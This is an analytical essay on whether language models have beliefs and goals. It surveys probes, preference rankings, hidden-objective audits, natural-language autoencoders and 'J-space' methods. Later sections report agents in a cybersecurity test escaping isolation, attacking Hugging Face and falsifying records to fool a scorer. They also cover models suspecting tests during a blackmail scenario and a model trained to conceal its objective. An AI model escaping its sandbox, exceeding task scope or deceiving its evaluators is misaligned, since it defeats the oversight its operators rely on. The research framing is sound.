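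The documents' success is evidence that training can sometimes change beliefs selectively, although the small network of Ramsey, Stich and Garon might suggest that it never can. But the researchers changed more than a single proposition. Each set of documents described a whole situation, with supporting evidence and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, either the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same. Dennett and Searle would have predicted roughly this need for context. The result does not show whether the model stores its original beliefs separately, since the training could change weights in many places.

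### Who chooses the proposition

Like Smolin and Wilder's questions, each of these methods starts with a proposition that a researcher has chosen. Azaria and Mitchell needed labeled sentences, while Burns and colleagues needed no labels but still had to supply the questions. A researcher editing a model has to decide which fact to change. A probe that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards can add an entry to the list of a model's beliefs, including one the model would never state, and can then be used on a million other sentences. It can't show that the list is complete, because it tests only the propositions that someone enters.

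Researchers can easily miss the right category to probe for. The first linear probes for Othello did badly because Li and colleagues were looking for black and white discs, while the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours". An opponent of the chess program in Dennett's story could notice its habit with its queen just by playing against it, but someone using a probe would have had to suspect the habit first.

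## Whether a model's stated goals are the goals it pursues (2025 and 2026)

Researchers can train a probe for beliefs on sentences they know to be true or false. Goals are neither true nor false, so researchers have no comparable labels for them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* expresses doubt that researchers can sort a model's internal states into beliefs, desires and intentions before they have studied how it behaves. But studying behaviour also leaves much about these states uncertain.

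### Two models that screen the same patients

Suppose two models decide which patients to screen for kidney disease. The first treats missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one, so it screens whenever four times the odds of disease exceed 1. The second treats a miss as only twice as bad, but its odds of disease are always twice the first's. If the first gives a patient odds of 1 to 3, the second gives odds of 2 to 3. Four times 1/3 and two times 2/3 are both 4/3, so both models screen. They will agree about every other patient too, because the choice depends only on the odds multiplied by how many times worse the model considers a miss than an unnecessary screening.

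These choices alone don't show which model gives more weight to missed illness. Asking the models for probabilities would help, since the first should report 25% and the second 40%, but only if they report what they believe. Bets would also help if winning is worth the same to a model whether the patient is ill or well. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent with coherent enough preferences acts as if it had definite probabilities and values, but his proof needs an assumption of this kind.

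Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, cites Savage's theorem and points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that an interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. This constrains beliefs more tightly than goals. For example, a model that has read a patient's record ought to conclude certain things about the patient, but what it ought to want is much less clear.

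A pattern of behaviour may also not reflect a goal, as with the chess program that brought its queen out early. If a coding agent puts a comment on every line, it may be trying to make the code readable, or it may only have picked up the habit from its training. Only an agent with the habit would keep adding comments where they made the code harder to read, but in ordinary use the two kinds of agent might look the same for months.

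### What ChatGPT wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discussed what a model desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). The familiar answer that it wants to predict the next word describes what developers rewarded in the first stage of training, but explains little about what the finished program does. A system that wanted its predictions to come true could fill the page with one repeated word, which is very easy to predict, but ChatGPT writes the poem or cover letter the user asked for. Frankish's answer, that it wants to play the chat game well, explains this behavior better, though it needs additions to cover agents that edit files and run programs.

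Goldstein and Lederman call their position objective interpretationism, and Goldstein summarised it in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr. He says tectonic plates are real if and only if the best geological theory includes them, and it includes them only if they help to explain what geologists observe. Psychological theories explain behaviour, so a system has a given belief or desire if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes it. The system does not need to contain a structured representation of each desire, and Goldstein rejects the suggestion that desires without one would be merely "as if".

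The newsletter's writer replied that geologists infer that plates exist as things with effects of their own, such as pushing up mountains. If a desire is only a pattern in what a system does, it is harder to say what has the effects, and Fodor would have said that nothing does. DeVita makes a related complaint in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. On Goldstein and Lederman's view, the chess program wants to get its queen out early if attributing that desire to it is part of the best theory of its play, but Cummins would say that it has no such desire.

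A system's goal may be real but minimal. *Desire homuncularism* argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has a complex model of the game but a goal as "thin" as a thermostat's. It suggests that the same may be true of language models, and quotes Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want almost nothing. A thin goal would be easy to list, but a reader might take "wants to win" to mean what it means for a person, who might also be disappointed to lose.

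Goldstein also thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of desires that belongs to a whole model. He and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent, a view he also discusses with Levinstein. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly attributes "quasi-desires" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. This approach handles personas well, but it means the question "what does ChatGPT want?" has no single answer. Developers who want to know whether a model is safe to release are asking about all the conversations it might have, which on this view means millions of agents that do not exist yet.

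### Ranking outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that belong to a model as a whole. It repeatedly asks the model to choose between two outcomes and checks whether the choices fit a consistent utility function, a single scale of value for all the outcomes.

Models sometimes choose differently when they get the same question twice, so the scale has to allow for chance. The project uses a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

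Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the fraction is about 1.41 and the model should choose x about 92% of the time. No choice of values can fit a model that usually prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, because tea would need a higher average value than itself, so a good fit is evidence that the model's preferences mostly avoid such cycles.

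The project's main finding is that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The project presents this as evidence that the models have their own value systems, which shape their decisions, and are not just repeating opinions from their training data. But coherence doesn't decide between these explanations, because a model that repeated the opinions of one consistent person would also be coherent.

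The choices are also answers to questions about imaginary situations. A person may rank charity above holidays in every comparison an interviewer offers and still spend all her savings on holidays. To show that the ranking guides action, researchers would have to give the model a task in which its actions would affect the ranked outcomes, without having just asked it about them.

The wording of the questions can also affect the results. A model that has to choose A or B cannot express indifference. If it picks whichever option comes first, researchers can detect this by asking in both orders, and the formula will then treat the two outcomes as equal. Other effects are harder to detect. For example, a model might rank policies one way when the question describes how many people each would save, and another way when it describes how many would die. Each set of answers could fit its own scale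 perfectly, so consistency within one wording does not show that the model would give the same ranking in another. Smolin and Wilder found that wording affected the screening decisions of strong models much less than those of weak ones, which is mildly encouraging. But their prompts stated how bad each outcome would be, which is what the researchers here are trying to discover.

If a ranking stays the same when the wording changes and also predicts what the model does, it is a good candidate for a goal missing from the model's stated list, since the model may never have described its priorities in general terms. If the ranking reverses when the wording changes, the model probably has no definite goal to list.

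### Learning to gamble

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model could describe one of its habits without seeing examples of it in the conversation. They trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always the riskier option. The training data never used the word "risk" or described the pattern, but the models described themselves as risk-taking when asked. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure.

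This is good evidence that questioning a model can sometimes reveal a tendency that nobody trained it to report. The early version of Atkinson and colleagues' model, by contrast, chose according to five weights and got most of them wrong when asked, although five numbers are much harder to report correctly than a general tendency to take risks.

The models' self-descriptions are accurate about their behavior but leave open what, if anything, the models are trying to achieve. Someone who always takes the gamble may enjoy uncertainty, think she is lucky, or not mind losing. "I take risks" fits all of these combinations of belief and desire. Similarly, the insecure code might come from an intention to harm users or from a habit of leaving out checks.

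The description might also come from a character that the model has learned to play. Wilder mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also changes traits that the training did not target. This is some evidence that the model adopts a persona that would explain the behaviour. A model trained on gambles might likewise adopt the persona of a bold person and call itself bold, as bold people do. The persona would then cause both the choices and the self-description, so the self-description would still help predict the choices.

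*Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier experiment, tested whether such reports draw on anything an outsider lacks. It trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They did better than other models trained on the same examples of that behaviour, so their advantage came from something not in those examples. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

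One modest explanation for the advantage is that a model asked whether it would take a certain bet may in effect work out what it would answer and report that. Similarly, Ruth can say whether she would accept a lift by considering the offer, without needing to know why she would accept. A model could predict its choices perfectly in this way without being able to state the goal behind them.

### An objective trained to stay hidden

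*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts a test by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which one team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training and, unlike Betley's models, to conceal this objective. Several other teams, which did not know the objective, found it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Their success relied heavily on samples of that data, and the team without them failed.

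The model's stated list left out its most important goal. Whether the elicitable list also left it out depends partly on the definition of "elicitable", because ideal questioning assumes that the system has no motive to conceal anything, and real interviewers can't arrange that. The expressible list could include the goal, because the successful teams put it into words.

"Concealed" may still suggest too much, because a person who hides a goal usually knows what she is hiding and adjusts her story when someone comes close to discovering it. Training a model to deny something could produce that behavior, or only a fixed habit of answering no, in which case the trainers did the concealing. Similarly, a model that exploits twenty biases might want high scores and use each bias as a means, or it might have twenty separate habits. One can tell these apart by informing the model of a new bias that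 it was never trained to exploit, since only a model that wants high scores has a reason to use it.

The investigators also had an advantage in the test because they knew there was something to find. The most helpful evidence was about how the model was trained. People outside the company that trains a model rarely get to see such evidence.

### What the agents were after

In July 2026, a question about AI agents' motives arose from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,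 METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" the goal of understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

The agents' beliefs make this reading plausible. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had a way of producing the flag for any of their tasks, so they hardly needed to steal flags. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had. Their mistake was reasonable, because they had inferred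 the check from the published paper about the test, and a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out that the public version of the scorer does include it.

An interpreter who assumed the agents' beliefs were true would therefore have got their goal wrong. An agent that knew its flag would pass would have had no reason to find out more about the scorer. Its desire to know how the scorer works makes sense only given its belief that the scorer checks how it got the flag, much as Ruth's umbrella makes sense only given her belief about rain.

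METR had unusually direct evidence: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, but many of these messages assigned work that other agents then did, so they are harder to dismiss as explanations made up afterward.

METR also had good reasons to word its findings cautiously. Its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In one case, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record on a small scale. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn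 it. It therefore couldn't run the most informative experiment, which would have been to tell new copies of the model that nobody would check how they got the flag and see whether they still took an interest in the scorer.

The agents' instructions asked them to exploit particular weaknesses, so any list based on those instructions would have omitted the goal. Unlike the audited model, whose objective was concealed, the agents discussed the goal freely among themselves. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks before joining it. They worked on disguising what they had done, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer. METR found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people.

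It is harder to say whose goal it was. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. "Wants the group to find a method" predicts this better than "wants to pass its own task". But some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag too early, so they may have believed they had little to lose. In that case, the two entries predict nearly the same behaviour, and the transcripts may not contain evidence to show which is right.

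At least one agent refused to join, reasoning that another agent was probably doing something malicious and that it should stay out of it. OpenAI had launched agents based on several models, so this agent may have had different weights from most of the others. If it ran on the same model as the others, the entry "is willing to attack another company to pass a test" would be wrong about this agent, and the opposite entry would be wrong about roughly 700 others.

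## Translating a model's activity into words, and what is left over (2026)

To find out what the agents in the July attack wanted, METR's investigators relied mainly on text the agents had written. Two months before the attack, Anthropic had published a method for producing text from a model's activations. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to choose a proposition to look for.

### From numbers to English and back

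Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. An autoencoder is a program that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more compact form. Here the input is a set of activations and the compact form is a passage of English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study, and each round of training has four steps:

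1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one word or part of a word.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in the place where it would normally receive a word. A fixed prompt asks it to describe them, and it writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and computes a guess at the original numbers.
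4. The training program compares the guess with the original. It adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring the guess closer, and it rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to good guesses.

The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs they became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each point, and later penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code anyway, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

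### What a score of 0.8 means

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A reconstruction from the descriptions scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no more accurate than guessing the average activations every time. Suppose a model had only two activations, with values (1, 0) after one word and (0, 1) after another. Guessing their mean, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each word. If the reconstructor guesses (0.7, 0.1) for the first word and (0.1, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1, and the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

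The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures distances between numbers, so it does not show that English captures 60% to 80% of what these models believe or that the rest cannot be put into words. Something trivial, such as the layout of a page, may change the numbers more than whether the model suspects a trick. A belief that was active in the same way in every text would not affect the score, because it would be part of the mean. Some of the error may also arise because the reconstructor produces the wrong numbers from a good description, or because the length of descriptions is limited.

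The results suggest that the score is a poor guide to how informative the descriptions are. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest of the three, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer, so the score does not reflect what the other layers contain.

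### Changing a rhyme

A description that allows a good reconstruction could still fail to explain what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written anything, already mentioned a rabbit.

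The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When they made this change large enough, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit" and produced the intended rhyme about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

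So the activations that the description picked out affect the rhyme. This is weaker evidence that the model had planned a rhyme, since adding anything connected with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The instructions at the start of a conversation indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not mentioned any particular answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and it did not seem to occur in the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public.

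### Unstated suspicions of a test

Developers especially want to know when a model suspects that they are testing it, because it may behave better in a test than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

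Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how common this is using descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript. It counts a transcript if another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. The rate was 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never said in that test that it suspected one. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for ordinary conversations.

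Counting a transcript when just one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test could easily have produced many false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 40% of ordinary conversations would be counted (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The rate of these mistakes must be far lower in ordinary conversations, though it may be higher in texts that look like tests.

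The rates also changed as one would expect if they tracked a belief. They rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with tests, and fell when they pushed them in the opposite direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same. But the method can miss a suspicion that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of points right next to the model's statement showed no awareness.

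Autoencoders also helped investigate the kind of model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to conceal its objective. According to Anthropic, AI agents without access to the training data discovered the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned several of the model's peculiar habits but not the objective behind them.

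### A correct shelf number and a wrong title

The descriptions sometimes include invented details. One description for the carrot couplet mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring points. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They also warn that the verbaliser, being a full language model, might infer things that the activations do not contain. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than false claims about the prompt, which anyone can check.

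*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that training on reconstruction gives no reason to trust claims of the second kind. Suppose a description states that certain activations respond to words like "sorry" and that they are the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to recover the activations. If so, the description might score just as well if the claim about softening bad news were deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Šekrst and Geld compare such a description to a witness's account that is good enough for the police to pick a suspect out of a line-up but does not establish what the suspect did that night.

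This is a fair criticism of the score. A false account may lose points if it leads the reconstructor to the wrong numbers. In a test limited to claims about the prompt, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims usually did more damage than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing false claims on unrelated subjects, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The proportion of false claims also stayed roughly constant throughout training.

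Editing the descriptions is a more independent check, though Šekrst and Geld think it shows less than it seems to. If changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description changes the model's choice, the activations affect that choice, but they might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. Similarly, the descriptions that mention tests may reflect how artificial a prompt looks, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. An interpretationist will care about this difference only if it affects what the model does. It could, because a model that believes it is being tested may have a reason to behave better that it would not get from just registering artificial wording.

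Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim about what the activations do and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This test is sensible, but researchers may not know which behaviour to expect from a suspected hidden goal. Until someone makes such checks, many of the claims in a list compiled from these descriptions could be wrong even if the descriptions reconstruct the activations well.

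### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published another method, which produces single words instead of sentences. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that make a model ready to use a particular word, whether or not the model then uses it.

Suppose someone slightly increases one activation at a middle layer. The activations at the final layer, which determine the model's next word, then change slightly too, both at that point in the text and at later points. The researchers calculated the rates of these changes and averaged them over many points in 1,000 texts. The result for each layer is a table of rates, known as a Jacobian:

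J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activations at the layer in question, and h_final is the activations at the final layer, at the same point or a later one. If increasing an activation by 0.01 typically increases a final activation by 0.02, the corresponding entry in the table J is 2. Multiplying a new set of activations by J estimates their typical effect at the end of the network. The model's usual last step then turns this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging over many texts matters because an activation might make a word more likely in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

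Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the model's activity made up of small combinations of these patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space makes up under 10% of the model's activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When a Claude model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, its J-space contained "ERROR". When the model had to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space before it answered 8. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

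This last result is closer to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought common sense requires than anything in their sixteen-proposition network. The researchers could change one component without changing the rest, and the model used that component to answer several kinds of question. But "France" is a concept and not a proposition. A list of such words does not show what the model takes to be true of France, or whether it believes a proposition about France or merely considers it.

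The difference between a word and a proposition matters when the words suggest that a model is suspicious. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". Those words could reflect a belief that Anthropic had staged the scene or a passing thought that it resembled a film. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it otherwise never did. The patterns evidently affected the model's behavior, whatever the right entry in a list of propositions would be.

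### Carrying on in Spanish

The researchers removed the most active J-space patterns at every point in a text to see what the rest of the network could do without them. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its success on multi-step problems fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhymes became worse than those of a much smaller model. Difficult tasks may be easier to disrupt, so this result alone does not show that the J-space has a special role. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence, because general damage to the network would not change an answer from 8 to 6.

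In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

It is hard to know which belief to list for this model, because its answers fit a belief that the passage is in French and its writing fits a belief that it is in Spanish. The model resembles Schwitzgebel's driver heading for the closed bridge, except that here the researchers caused the conflict. Searle might say that the model's ability to write Spanish belongs to its Background, and that the model can use this ability without believing that the text is Spanish. Either way, ideal questioning would not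 reveal what guides the writing, but an observer can describe it in a sentence. Something outside the J-space can therefore still be put into words.

The J-space results also give some support to the elicitable list. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although it had not been trained on how to behave in those situations. Removing the patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" largely reversed the improvement. In this case, the principles the model would have stated if asked seem to have helped guide its behaviour even when nobody asked.

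The basic version of the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the method's results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues think it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model can put into words.

### Concepts without human counterparts

Both methods produce human words, so they are badly suited to finding a distinction for which people have no concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use such distinctions, which they call xeno-representations. A pattern qualifies only if it recurs reliably and changing it has consistent effects on what the model does. Researchers could then locate, measure and alter the pattern without being able to say what it represents.

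They imagine, for example, a pattern that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say each of these upsets an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact that this description only approximates.

Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. They point out that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because they look for them. Even when a method needs no predefined labels, people usually judge it by whether they can name what it finds. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of real examples as strong evidence against xeno-representations, but it doesn't show that they exist.

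Pierucci and colleagues also discuss a real case in which familiar concepts explained a model's behaviour poorly. During cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was working in a simulation, when it had reached real systems. If this belief explained its attacks, clearer evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them, but it did not reliably do so. Anthropic then warned against inferring Claude's beliefs from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that an alien concept was responsible. One familiar explanation is that the model was set on finishing its task whether or not the systems were real.

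### Ten light switches

The general argument for a gap between models and human descriptions relies on counting. Pierucci and colleagues use "property" to mean any way of dividing a system's possible states into those that have it and those that lack it. A system whose state consists of ten bits, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each state either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27²⁰⁰ strings of 200 characters, or about 10²⁸⁶. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if each one described a different property, only about one property in 10²² would have a description of that length.

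The shortage disappears if the descriptions can be slightly longer. Writing 1 or 0 for each of the 1,024 states specifies a property completely, and in the 27-character alphabet this information fits into 216 characters. If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be too few descriptions even if they could be any finite length, as there were for the possible positions of a mountain peak. But computers store activations with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues accept that for real networks the difficulty is the length of the descriptions, which can be enormous. A full table for a large model would need an entry for every possible combination of its activations.

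A more serious problem is that the argument applies equally to a row of ten light switches. They too have 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, nearly all of them arbitrary collections of settings, and nobody thinks the switches have concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a property counts as a representation only if a model uses it, and that only experiments can show which properties it uses.

The distinctions a model can use are also limited, because its weights and the program that runs them together form a finite description of them all. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. Nobody could understand the model by reading them, but counting cannot show that the expressible list leaves out anything the model uses, if entries can be of any length. Some entries might still have to be too long or too strange for a person to understand.

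### Circles and triangles

Research on the geometry of models' activations has found representations that do not look like sentences. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as a circle and use the circle in calculations. A circle puts Saturday next to Sunday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51.4 degrees (360/7) from the next, and counting forward means turning through that angle once per day.

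If Sunday is 0 and Saturday is 6, the day n days after day d is (d + n) mod 7, where "mod 7" means the remainder after dividing by 7. Five days after Saturday is 11 mod 7, which is 4, or Thursday. The sentence "Monday follows Sunday" does not convey that the model stores the days as a circle, but one more sentence can, and readers can easily picture the circle as a clock face with seven hours.

In 2025, Alexander Modell and colleagues developed a theory of how curved representations arise in language models. In 2026, Usha Bhalla and colleagues studied how well sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate directions, can recover these shapes. If a sparse autoencoder gave each stretch of a circle its own label, it would divide one continuous shape into separate entries, and the number of entries would depend on the autoencoder.

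A more complicated shape can arise when a model has to keep track of something hidden. Suppose a machine prints a stream of 0s and 1s. In mode A it prints 1 with probability 0.8, and in mode B with probability 0.2. After each symbol, it stays in the same mode with probability 0.9. Someone who begins with a credence of 0.5 in mode A and sees a 1 should raise it to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

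The machine may now change modes, so her credence that it will be in mode A for the next symbol is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Ten symbols can form 1,024 sequences, which can lead to many different credences.

If a source has three hidden modes, every set of credences about them corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one mode. The points that a perfect reasoner could reach may form a pattern with detail at every scale. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small network to predict the output of such a source and found this pattern in the network's activations, although it had seen only the symbols the source produced.

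Each point in the pattern translates into an entry of the kind Lewis proposed, such as "believes to degree 0.74 that the machine is in mode A", even though the pattern looks nothing like a list of beliefs. A rule for updating the credences generates all the other points. In these cases mathematics puts the model's states into words more exactly than everyday language could.

The translation was possible because the researchers had designed the source and knew what its modes were. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the hidden causes of everything people write. Someone could find a triangle in a chatbot's activations and describe its shape perfectly without knowing what its corners stood for. Likewise, a person could use the formula for the circle to calculate the positions of seven points without knowing that they represented days. To find that out, she would have to compare the points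 with the texts that produce them.

She might find that no existing concept fits. That would not show that people could never have one, since William III had no concept of a nuclear weapon and people do now. She could name the pattern and show students examples until they recognised new ones, much as readers might learn Chalmers's new notation for a thought log. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes describe concepts that people currently lack, and sometimes concepts that people cannot have. Experiments could provide good evidence that people lack a concept. It is much harder to see what would establish that they cannot have it, because a class that failed to learn it might only have needed better examples.
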